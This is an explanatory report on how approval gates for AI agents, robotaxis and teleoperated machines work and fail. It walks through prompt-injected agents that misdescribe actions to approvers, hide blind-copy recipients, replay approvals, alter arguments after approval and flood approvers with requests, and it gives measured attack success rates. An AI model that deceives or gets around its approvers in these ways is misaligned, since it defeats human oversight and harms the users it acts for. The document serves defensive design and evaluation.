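# Remote authorization of autonomous actions under latency, outages and compromise

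## What is remote authorization, and how can it fail?

Remote authorization requires a machine or program that can act by itself to get consent from a distant person or service before it takes certain actions. Robotaxi operators, railways, card networks and nuclear forces all use some form of it. Companies now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent may move money, send messages or delete data as it works.

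### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company has asked an AI agent to reduce its cloud bill. The agent finds a production database (one set up for live services) with no recent traffic and proposes to delete it. AI agents act through tool calls. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) defines a tool call as the name of a tool, such as "send e-mail", and the arguments given to it. Here the tool deletes databases, and the argument is the name of the database to delete.

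*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway, a program on a separate machine, that would handle this call. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the call changes. It then checks the call against the company's policy to decide whether to run it, refuse it, or obtain approval. Deletion needs approval, so the gateway stores the call and returns only a reference number to the agent.

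The database's owner now opens an approval page on a phone. The page comes directly from the gateway, not through the agent. It shows the tool, target and arguments from the stored call, and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted. If the owner consents, the phone signs the digest with a cryptographic key that it holds, and the gateway verifies the signature. When the agent returns with its reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent now sends a different database name, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. If the owner refuses or lets the request expire, the gateway does not execute the call.

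Some designs check an action again after the owner approves it. In *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, a person's approval only updates the recorded state, and the system then evaluates the action again by the same process as before. If the policy changed during the wait, the system can still block a deletion that someone has just approved.

### Four parts, and why the check sits outside the agent

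The example has four parts. The *agent*, which can be software, a vehicle or a robot, proposes the action and would carry it out. The *link* carries the request and the answer. The *approver* is whoever must consent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows this to be a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow. The *enforcement point*, here the gateway, checks whether a valid approval exists and then executes or blocks the action.

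An enforcement point of this kind does more than ordinary access control, which controls who may access which data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the check to actions, so an agent with full permission to read a database can still be stopped from sending a message or moving funds.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises against relying on an instruction to the language model to ask before it deletes anything, although this is the easiest check to add. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations enforce human approval in the surrounding system where they can, because a model may lose track of an instruction and an attacker may get round it. AI agents read e-mails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and text planted there can redirect the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Errico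 (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, therefore classes the model, its memory and the software around it as untrusted. An attacker who takes over an agent also controls any permission check the agent runs on itself.

Under a test proposed by Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent still cannot produce the approval. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's chat window fails this test because the agent writes the question and can reach the channel that carries the answer. A signing key stored on the agent's computer also fails.

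Errico compares a gateway on the network, outside the agent, with a hook, which is code inside the agent's software that runs before each tool call. The hook has access to the user's original request and the whole conversation, which help establish whether the user asked for a deletion. But a bug or malicious code can call the tool without going through the hook. The gateway has less context but is much harder to avoid, provided that all of the agent's traffic to its tools has to pass through it. This condition is hard to meet. An agent with a direct connection to the database can delete it without going through the gateway, so the gateway, not the agent, should hold the database password.

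The underlying rule, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975, is that a system must check every access to every object (reprinted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). They were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with foreign partners, warns that if a system checks an AI agent's permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit the earlier approval.

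### Approval, veto, monitoring and remote control

Requiring approval before an action is one of several ways to involve a distant person. The others treat the lack of a reply differently, even though they look similar on a diagram.

| Arrangement | What happens | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | The agent proposes and waits; the person says yes or no | No: the action does not happen |
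| Veto within a time window | The agent announces the action and carries it out unless the person objects in time | Yes: the action goes ahead |
| Monitoring with a stop button | The agent acts without asking; the person watches and can interrupt | Carry on |
| Direct remote control (teleoperation) | The person controls the machine's movement through a continuous stream of commands | No command at all: the machine needs a built-in response |

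An approval requirement is what Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls a "prescript", a rule that must be followed before access is allowed and that makes room for human judgment. A veto corresponds to level six of the ten-level scale of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000. At that level, the person has a limited time to stop the action before the computer goes ahead. A veto suits routine work because an absent supervisor does not hold it up, but if the warning never reaches the supervisor, their silence still counts as consent.

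A stop button helps only if an action lasts long enough for someone to stop it. A person can interrupt an agent that spends an hour copying files, but a deletion may finish before anyone reads the alert, leaving only audit and repair. IMDA accordingly distinguishes agents that need approval at critical steps, such as deleting a database, from agents that a person only observes. One system can combine several of these arrangements, for example by requiring approval for deletions and monitoring everything else.

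In remote control, unlike the other arrangements, the machine does not propose actions. If the link drops, a remotely driven vehicle stops receiving instructions, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it will brake, hold its course or do something else. *Remote assistance* sounds similar but belongs with approval, because the distant person answers the machine's question or confirms its plan while the machine keeps control of its own movement.

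### Which actions need consent

A person who must approve every action soon starts approving them without scrutiny, so a designer has to pick out the consequential ones. This choice depends on how far an action can be undone, how much harm it can do, and how quickly the chance to act passes.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. A deleted database can be restored if it has a tested backup, but not if it has none. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that sends e-mails to outsiders. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, sorts actions into five tiers by consequence and reversibility. Reading a file needs no approval, publishing a grade needs a person's consent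 to that exact grade, and deleting data needs either two people or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

Harm is harder to grade because it may lie in a sequence of calls rather than in any single call, and rules that grade each call separately will miss harm of this kind. In Errico's example, company policy permits an agent to read customer records and to send e-mail, but an agent that reads the records and then immediately sends an e-mail may be leaking them.

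Guidance for software agents grades actions mainly by these two properties, sometimes with the likelihood of error added. That suits actions that can wait a few days, such as deleting the unused database. Freezing an account while a thief empties it or swerving around a fallen ladder cannot wait, and for actions like these the third property may rule out a distant approver altogether. The hardest cases combine great harm, irreversibility and little time.

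The Australian Cyber Security Centre assigns this sorting to the system's designers or operators, never to the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives a reason in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. A language model that reads the same untrusted text as the request could be tricked into labelling a dangerous action as low-risk, so AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final classification.

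### Four ways the answer can go wrong

**The answer comes late.** Latency, the time a message takes between agent and approver, may be a fraction of a second on a good link, but a person may take hours to check their phone, and the situation can change in the meantime. If the agent asks on Tuesday, a colleague connects a new billing service to the database on Wednesday, and the owner approves on Thursday, the result is a *stale approval*, one based on facts that no longer hold. Effect binding, which ties an approval to the exact action and all its details, does not prevent this, because the action is the same and only its consequences have changed. In the Texas slides, each approval therefore has an expiry time, and the program rechecks the facts just before execution.

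**No answer comes.** The phone may have no signal, the approval service may have crashed, or the owner may be asleep. At the gateway, all of these look the same as an owner who has read the request and is still deciding. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the system notifies a second reviewer or a manager, or falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action.

**An honest approver makes a mistake.** The owner recognises the database's name, does not know that the payroll system reads from it once a month, and taps "approve". AWS says a common fault is showing reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasons, its data or the likely consequences. Cryptography does not prevent this mistake, because the signature proves only that the owner's phone approved the deletion. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action even when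 the screen displays it accurately. An approver can also wrongly refuse a request, which can leave a leaking database online.

**An attacker controls the answer.** The attacker may have stolen the approver's phone and its code, or may have bribed or threatened the approver. Errico classes human approvers as only partly trusted because no gateway can detect coercion. An attacker can also falsify the description of the action, so that an honest approver consents to something else. Where silence counts as consent, an attacker can get an action approved by cutting the link during the veto window.

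### When refusing is safe and when it is not

An enforcement point without a valid approval *fails closed* if the action does not happen and *fails open* if the action goes ahead. Nearly all the advice for software agents is to fail closed. Errico's gateway does this, so tool calls fail when the gateway is down. A hook inside the agent can fail either way, and Errico recommends closed. IMDA recommends denial by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that has no approval rule.

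Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for denying access by default. If a mechanism grants access only with explicit permission, a flaw in it tends to cause a wrongful refusal, "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". A flaw in a mechanism that lists what to forbid lets someone in and may go unnoticed. They were writing about stored information, where refusing a request changes nothing.

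A payment works in much the same way. If the approver does not answer, the money stays in the account and the payer can try again. The delay may lead to a late fee or annoy a supplier, but a second attempt can still put things right.

Suppose a driverless car stops in the middle lane of a motorway because it cannot interpret an obstacle. It sends a remote assistant a request to confirm a path around the obstacle, but the link fails. Without approval, the car does not move. It has failed closed, but fast-moving traffic could still hit it. The car needs a *safe state*, a condition that it can reach and hold unaided at acceptable risk, known in driving as a "minimal risk condition". The hard shoulder may provide one, but the car has to drive there, so its designers must allow it at least that one manoeuvre without fresh permission.

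Failing closed means refusing a request that can't be authorized, which doesn't always leave the world in a safe state. Refusing a payment is usually safe, so writers on software can treat the two as the same. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, for instance, tells organisations to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and calls this setting fail-safe. This is sound advice for an agent working with a database, but for a car in live traffic, stopping may be the most dangerous option.

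### The central tension

Measures against unauthorized action tend to make authorized action less available. Suppose that at a given moment the link works with probability *l*, the approver is reachable with probability *a*, and the enforcement point works with probability *e*, and that the three fail independently. A system that fails closed can then obtain and use a legitimate approval only with probability *l* × *a* × *e*, which cannot exceed the smallest of the three. Requiring a second approver adds another factor to the product. A stricter identity check also adds one, though less visibly, because it turns away some legitimate approvers who have lost a key or changed phones.

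Failing open avoids the problem but removes the protection, since anyone who can interrupt the link can then obtain the action. Nuclear planners call this conflict the "always/never" dilemma, because a weapon must always work on a legitimate order and never work without one. Giving permission in advance partly eases this conflict. One example is a lease, which ends at a set time unless the approver renews it. The agent can keep working during an outage until the lease ends, but in that time it can also keep doing something the approver would now forbid if reachable.

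## How can an approval be tied to one exact action?

A valid approval can still authorize the wrong action. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to e-mail a weekly report to their boss, but an attacker has taken over the agent through text planted in a web page. The agent prepares the e-mail, adds a blind copy to the attacker's address, and asks for approval with a message that accurately describes the report, the boss and the subject line but omits the blind copy. The user taps "approve" on their own phone, and the agent sends the report to both the boss and the attacker.

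The example comes from a study of such failures that Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026. Their criterion requires an approval that a compromised agent cannot produce and that covers exactly the action that executes. The example meets the first requirement because the agent cannot tap the user's phone. It fails the second because the user agreed to a sentence that the agent wrote, and the e-mail did more than that sentence described. Effect binding solves part of this problem, but the rest depends on who writes the text that the approver reads.

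### Dynamic linking in European payments

Banks had the same problem with one-time codes. An ordinary code proves that someone has the customer's phone, but it contains nothing about the payment, so a thief who tricks the customer into reading it out can use it to approve any transfer.

European Union rules require "dynamic linking" when a customer confirms a remote electronic payment. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a 2018 regulation, the payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and generate a code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code, so a code for paying €40 to a bookshop cannot be used to send €4,000 elsewhere. The provider must also protect the displayed details from tampering, because a payer who sees a false amount could approve a payment they didn't intend.

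Binding covers only the fields the designers choose. For a batch of payments, the rule requires the code to match the total and the list of payees. As worded, it does not seem to void the code if someone shifts part of the total from one listed payee to another.

Payee and amount capture most of what matters in a single payment, but an agent's tool call may have a dozen fields, any of which can do harm. Kodathala and colleagues tested a design that tied the approval to every field but displayed only payee and amount. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time against a simulated approver, compared with 6% when the display showed the whole call. The narrow display left out the subject, text and extra recipient of an injected e-mail.

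### From the proposed call to the executed call

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to study what each protection contributes. ASU handled the database deletion described in the previous section, and it works in five steps.

The gateway describes each call in a standard form that records the tool, the kind of effect (such as read, delete, send or pay), every argument with its type, every recipient or other target, the user and session, and an expiry time. The same action can be written in many ways, so the gateway converts file paths to full paths and puts e-mail addresses in lower case. Otherwise a path that looks harmless could lead to a different file. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any other. It also allows only one amount per call, because an agent could add a negative amount to make a large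 payment look small to an automatic check. The gateway leaves the agent's own explanation out of the description.

The digest of a description *d* is *h* = H(C(*d*)), where C writes the description as one fixed sequence of characters and H is SHA-256, a standard function for computing digests. Comparing digests exposes any change to the details after approval. C matters because two programs that write the same number differently will compute different digests. The researchers found this flaw in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an approval system for agents. For three of five sample decimal numbers, a checking program in another programming language would get a different digest. It would then fail closed, refusing a legitimate approval.

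**Trusted code should write what the approver reads.** The gateway builds the approval card from the description, and two different actions must never produce the same card. In the e-mail example, the card's title lists both recipients and a warning line gives their number, while the agent's explanation stays in the untrusted box. The gateway also makes invisible characters visible, flags long values that it has shortened, and separates names chosen by the agent from the gateway's labels. Without these rules, an agent could push the harmful part of a command off the screen or imitate a trusted label.

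**Have the approver's device sign.** The gateway sends the phone a challenge to sign with its private key, known as a passkey:

*c* = H(C(label, *h*, request identifier, *n*, *g*))

The label marks the message as an ASU approval. *n* is a random number that the gateway uses once. *g* is the digest of any standing permission the user grants by ticking "allow similar", and is empty otherwise. Together with the expiry time, *n* and the identifier prevent the agent from reusing an old approval. In one test of a weaker design, an $80 payment went through twice because an approval was reused. An agent that registers its own passkey can approve its own calls, so ASU requires a one-time code, delivered separately, before it accepts a user's first key.

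The gateway executes only the stored description of the action. Before doing so, it marks the approval as used in a single indivisible operation, so two simultaneous retries cannot both succeed. If another system has to perform the action, the gateway can instead issue a short-lived token containing the digest, and that system must refuse any token it has already received.

On a laptop, the gateway typically took 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that required approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, excluding network delay and the time the person took to decide.

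Kodathala and colleagues break their criterion down into seven properties, which they also use to assess other systems.

| Property | What it requires | How an approval can fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing under the agent's control can read, forge, answer or reuse the approval | The agent answers its own chat prompt |
| Effect binding | The call that runs has the digest that the user's device signed | The recipient changes after approval |
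| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and permits at most one execution | One approval pays twice |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code writes everything on the card except one labelled box, and different actions look different | The agent's summary omits a blind copy |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider with the user's public key can verify what the device signed | Nobody can later prove which action the user's device approved |
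| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the user approved, for a limited time and number of uses | Permission to send status e-mails reaches a new recipient |
| Flood resistance | The system limits requests and locks out an agent after repeated refusals | The agent asks until the user gives in |

### What the proof assumes

The researchers checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security claim or finds an attack against it. In their model, the attacker chooses every tool call and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can open any number of sessions. Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs. It proved that one approval leads to at most one execution, and that a call runs only if the user has approved that same call for that same request.

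The link between the executed call and the user's consent depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, only the holder of the device can register a user's first key, and the page shows the card that matches the challenge it sends to the phone. Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed from the model.

The agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to a friend, and if the user believes it and signs, the signature will still be valid.

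The assumption about the page is needed because a passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user sees only what the page shows. Someone who controls the page can display one action and get a signature for another, as happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In ASU, the gateway serves the page and the agent cannot alter it, so the user has to trust the gateway instead of the agent.

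A proof about a model also does not rule out errors in the real program. The researchers assumed in the model that different actions always produce different cards, and they checked this in their code only by testing. The model omits the random number and the expiry time because the request identifier already prevents reuse within the model.

### What binding and a trusted card achieved

The experiments compared ASU with eight other arrangements, including no approval, a "yes" in the agent's chat, a one-time code, and a card written by the agent. In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully compromised agent tried one technique at a time against simulated approvers. The researchers judged success by what reached a mock record of payments, messages and files, and ignored the agent's report.

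The test results for binding matched the proof. When an approval named only the session, the agent could always change the arguments afterwards, replay the approval, extend a permission to a new recipient, or redirect a file shortcut. With the same simulated approver, all four attacks failed every time against ASU. Binding blocked changed arguments, replays and redirected shortcuts after the decision, so the approver's skill made no difference to those three. Whether the agent could extend a permission did depend on how carefully the approver read.

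Lying about the action is harder to stop. The researchers tested this with AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which an attacker plants text to misdirect an agent. They replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. Each time, the agent requested the attacker's action but described the one the user wanted. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | Trusted card with the agent's explanation | Trusted card without it |
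|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what is shown with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The study's main result, the fall from 0.54 to 0.03, assumes that the comparing approver checks the whole card against the correct one and never misses a difference, which no real person could do. The remaining 3% were actions, such as fetching a web page, that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. For an approver who believed the agent, the trusted card made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. A cautious design would therefore hide the explanation or leave it out, although an approver may need the agent's reasons to judge an unusual request.

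Some deployed agents already send their approval requests to a language model instead of a person, so the researchers also tested 15 current models from nine companies. Each model received 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, along with the user's original instruction. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted card, and every model did better with the card. All 15 approved the blind-copy e-mail when given the agent's description but refused it when given the card.

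The 30% depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the attacks. When the agent's description left out the extra recipient, no reviewer could find it, and the models caught none of those cases. They caught 96% of attacks that used a look-alike web address, because the description repeated the address. With the trusted card, the models did worst on visible substitutions, such as two swapped digits in an account number, but still caught 88% of them. The agent's explanation hardly affected the models once they could see the card, whereas the simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote.

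The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when shown the agent's description. The test messages contained placeholder text, which the card displayed, and many models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. This was the reason for 88 of the 103 wrongful refusals, and without those 88 the rate would be about 2%. Even so, a more detailed card gives an approver more to object to, and a wrongful refusal blocks legitimate work.

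### Where the design did not help

Moving the approval to a phone produced no measurable benefit in the experiments. The researchers compared ASU with a trusted card shown on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature. Results were the same in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The three differences arose because only ASU offered the "allow similar" option. Matching results were almost inevitable because no experiment let the attacker take over the computer's screen. The case for a phone is that such attackers exist and that its signature gives outsiders something to verify, but the experiments tested neither advantage.

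The "allow similar" option cut the agent's success rate at reaching a new recipient from 20% to zero when the approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a change. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because a single careless tap also approved later uses.

Flooding the approver with requests remained a serious weakness. A compromised agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits, it always got an approval eventually. ASU allows only one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true rates could be much higher or lower. The limits reduce the number of attempts, but the approver can still mistakenly approve one of those that remain.

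Approval also cannot stop actions that the policy allows without it. When the gateway had no limit on the combined amount, ten payments of $50 to a known payee reached $500 without an approval request. Adding a limit stopped the attack completely in the tests, although a limit on totals cannot catch every harmful chain of actions.

The study used simulated approvers instead of people, and the researchers chose how often they would miss a difference. One of them, for example, overlooked a changed name in an e-mail address 20% of the time. The figures for flooding depend on those assumptions, as do the results of a further simulation in which each request made the next approval more likely. In that simulation, 62% of attacks got through when approvers were asked about no actions, 35% when they were asked about every action, and 31% when they were asked only about amounts and new payees. The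 ranking of these policies changed when the researchers altered their assumptions about fatigue. The results for changed arguments, replayed approvals and redirected shortcuts are much firmer, because binding blocks these attacks however carelessly the approver reads.

### What agent software does by default

Approval before an action is already common. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use relied on some form of it. To see what these approval steps guarantee, they audited ten runtimes, the software packages that developers use to build and run agents. They tested nine with a stand-in for the language model and inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, without running it. One runtime, smolagents, had no built-in approval.

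Effect binding, which ties an approval to one exact action, could be measured in eight cases. Three kept the approved action fixed: OpenAI's Agents SDK, the code-approval feature of Microsoft's AutoGen, and the software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI applications to tools. Google's Agent Development Kit resisted changes made through its normal controls, but not changes by someone with access to its stored sessions. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the action could still change after approval. LangGraph, for instance, runs whatever arguments are in its saved state when it resumes, so anyone who can edit that state can alter an approved action.

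Some systems that bound the action correctly still allowed an approval to be reused. In five cases, restoring an earlier saved state and resuming made an approved action run twice, because the approval had no single-use number or expiry of its own. The researchers could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none of them limited the number of requests. By their reading, none of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

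These results are for default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps by storing approvals separately and resuming only from a trusted service. The audit also left out the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, whose code is proprietary, so it does not show how their approval prompts behave. Microsoft's toolkit, which the researchers tested separately, rejected every change made after approval and allowed each approval to be used only once. It opened 50 requests without blocking any, because its designers leave flood control to the surrounding system.

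### How existing standards carry an approval

One established protocol for the messages between agent and approver is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) specify in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*. It suits cases where the user is not at the application that needs consent, such as during a call to a bank. The application sends a request to an identity provider, the service that checks who the user is. The provider returns a request identifier with an expiry time and contacts the user's phone. If the user agrees, the application receives an access token, and the identifier stops working.

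On its own, CIBA does little to tie an approval to a specific action. The application can supply a short message, such as a random code, that appears on both devices so that the user can match them. This links the two devices but does not tie the approval to the details of a payment. To guard against unwanted requests, CIBA can also require the user to give the application a secret code each time. The application is not allowed to store the code, so this defence is awkward for an agent that works while its user is away.

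A companion standard, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, supplies the missing details through structured fields, such as the amount, currency, payee and account number of a transfer. A CIBA request can include these fields, and the authorization server, which in CIBA is the identity provider, uses them to ask for consent. The server must reject any field it does not recognise. It then makes the approved fields available to the service that will carry out the action. If the payment service enforces them, a compromised application cannot turn an approval for one payee into a payment to another.

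This combination still provides less than ASU. The standard leaves the display of the fields to each deployment, so it does not guarantee a card that shows every recipient. The user's device does not sign the details, and the token is what Kodathala and colleagues call a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. A token can also remain valid after the action it was meant for. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' payment example, it is valid for an hour, so the payment service itself must ensure that the money moves only once.

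AI agents more often use a newer mechanism, defined in the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). It lets a server, the program that provides a tool, send the user a question through the client, the application in which the agent runs. In form mode, the client displays the server's message and returns the user's answer. The user can accept, decline or cancel, so merely closing the window does not count as consent.

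Form mode alone does not bind an approval to a specific effect. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. A message padded with hundreds of invisible characters also reached the client unchanged. Whether users can see what they are approving therefore depends on how the server writes the question and how the client displays it.

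The other mode opens a web page that neither the client nor the language model can inspect, much like ASU's approval page. The Model Context Protocol requires this mode for passwords, access keys and payment credentials. As worded, the requirement does not cover a yes-or-no question about deleting a database, which can still go through a form. The server must check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, since an attacker could otherwise send the link to someone else and use that person's consent. An "accept" in this mode shows only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to find out separately whether they completed the approval.

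Under *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), part of a July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the server ends the first request when it asks its question, and the client sends the whole call again with the user's answer. The server can attach a block of data that the client must return unchanged. Because the call passes through the client a second time, the server has to make sure it is still the same call.

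Under the revised rules, servers are to treat the returned data as if an attacker had written it. If the data affects what the user may do, the server must protect it against tampering. The server should also include in the data the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the main parameters, so that an answer about one call does not work for another. Because the digest is only recommended, each server's developer decides whether to implement effect binding. These measures do not stop the same answer from working twice before it expires, so a server that needs single use must keep its own record of the answers it has accepted.

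## What does delay cost, and when is it worth waiting for an answer?

Even an approval that covers the right action takes time to arrive. Engineers began measuring the effects of delay in the early 1960s with teleoperation, or direct remote control. Steering a machine differs from approving its plans, but engineers learned from these early experiments why delay causes problems and how to reduce them.

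### Moving and waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) timed people doing a simple task with a remote manipulator, a mechanical arm or hand that follows an operator's movements. If the link is delayed, an operator who keeps moving is reacting to an old picture. By the time they see that the arm has gone too far, it has gone further, and their correction may overshoot the other way.

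Most operators found a solution by themselves, as Ferrell reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965). They made a short movement without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy makes the duration of a task predictable. In simplified form, it is

*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *nL*

where *T*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *n* is the number of waits and *L* is the round-trip latency. A 20-second task with eight waits takes 48 seconds if the latency is 3.5 seconds.

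Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested this relationship on a more capable arm, which copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg while watching a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay did the most harm during final positioning, where the operator needed the most precision and therefore the most feedback.

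A faster link reduces *L*, but nothing can shorten the time a signal needs to cross space. Black put the round trip to the Moon through a relay satellite at five to six seconds. The alternative is to reduce *n*. Under *supervisory control*, the person sets a goal, such as "pick up that block", and the machine senses and corrects its own movements until it reaches it. The operator then waits once per goal instead of once per movement. With a single wait, the 20-second task would take 23.5 seconds, provided the machine can do its part alone.

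Supervisory control is necessary on Mars. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there, depending on where the planets are. With a 40-minute round trip, the eight waits alone would last more than five hours. Controllers therefore send a rover a batch of instructions, often for a whole day, and the rover avoids rocks on its own.

Remote surgery allows much less delay because the surgeon guides each cut by sight and cannot keep pausing while a patient bleeds. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Each movement of the surgeon's hand appeared on the screen about 155 milliseconds later.

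Remote assistance and approval are forms of supervisory control. The machine handles everything that needs a fast response, and the distant person occasionally answers a question. An agent that waits for an answer before each of 40 steps still incurs the delay 40 times, so the number of questions can matter more than the speed of the link.

### How much delay can a remote driver tolerate?

Driving a car remotely needs continuous feedback, so researchers have looked for the latency at which it becomes unsafe. The most commonly quoted figure is 300 ms, from a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues. According to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), drivers in that experiment performed about as well with 150 ms of latency as with none. At 300 ms they did clearly worse on complex tasks, such as steering between pylons, but often coped with simple or slow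 ones.

These figures include only the delay that the experimenters added. Every simulator also has some delay of its own, so the drivers' total delay was longer. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured 413 ms between a steering command and the matching picture in their own simulator before they added any delay. Their 25 participants then drove with another 100 or 300 ms, for totals of roughly 500 or 700 ms, and with better or worse video.

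Longer latency and poorer video each increased the drivers' workload and modestly affected their driving. With 300 ms of added latency and the better of the two reduced video settings, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. With the poorer setting, the researchers could not show that speed stayed within that margin. Speed is a weak measure of safety, since a driver can maintain speed and still brake too late. The results do not show a single latency at which remote driving becomes dangerous, and the limit depends on the task, the speed and the video quality.

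Germany has nevertheless written a number into law. An ordinance in force from December 2025 to November 2030, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), allows remote driving on public roads at up to 80 km/h. It adds the time from camera to screen to the time from the driver's controls to the car's steering or brakes. The sum may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the car slows down. If *v* is the current speed and *L* the measured latency in seconds, the new maximum speed is

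*v*ₙₑw = *v* × 0.2 / *L*

This holds constant the distance the car travels before the driver can respond to what the camera sees, excluding the driver's own reaction time. At 50 km/h and 0.2 seconds of latency, that distance is 2.78 metres. If latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the limit falls to 40 km/h. If latency is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches that speed, the system repeats the calculation from there and lowers the limit to 32 km/h, so a lasting delay gradually brings the car close to a stop.

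Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport also requires an automatic emergency brake in the car and, on motorways, a lane-keeping system. The car therefore handles the fastest responses itself, even when a person is steering it remotely.

### What seven companies reported

The German limit applies to remote driving, but robotaxi companies mostly use remote assistance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and his office published their answers in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table gives the latency figures from that report.

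| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |
| Waymo | 150 ms for assistants in the US, 250 ms for those overseas | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |

All of these figures except Motional's are one-way, while the German limit applies to the round trip. If the return trip takes equally long, an exchange with one of Waymo's overseas assistants takes about half a second, and only the fastest of May Mobility's connections would meet the German limit for remote driving. The companies may also have measured different things, since a figure for the network alone leaves out the time cameras and screens take.

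Markey's office cites the 300 ms finding as evidence that latency can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or US federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Delayed video disrupts a remote driver's steering, but a car with a remote assistant still steers and brakes for itself, so latency harms remote assistance mainly by making the assistant's answer out of date.

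The report suggests that May Mobility's worst case of 500 ms may be too slow for a car in a dangerous situation, but it gives no evidence specific to remote assistance. A car that has stopped and requested help loses almost nothing in half a second, while a car moving at 50 km/h travels seven metres in that time. The remote assistant also has to look at the scene and decide, which usually takes longer than the transmission, and may have other cars waiting. A car that needs an answer within half a second to avoid a crash therefore cannot depend on a remote person.

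Tesla's missing figures matter more than Aurora's. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, so the research on remote driving applies to them. At that speed a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms, which is tolerable in an empty car park but less so beside a pedestrian.

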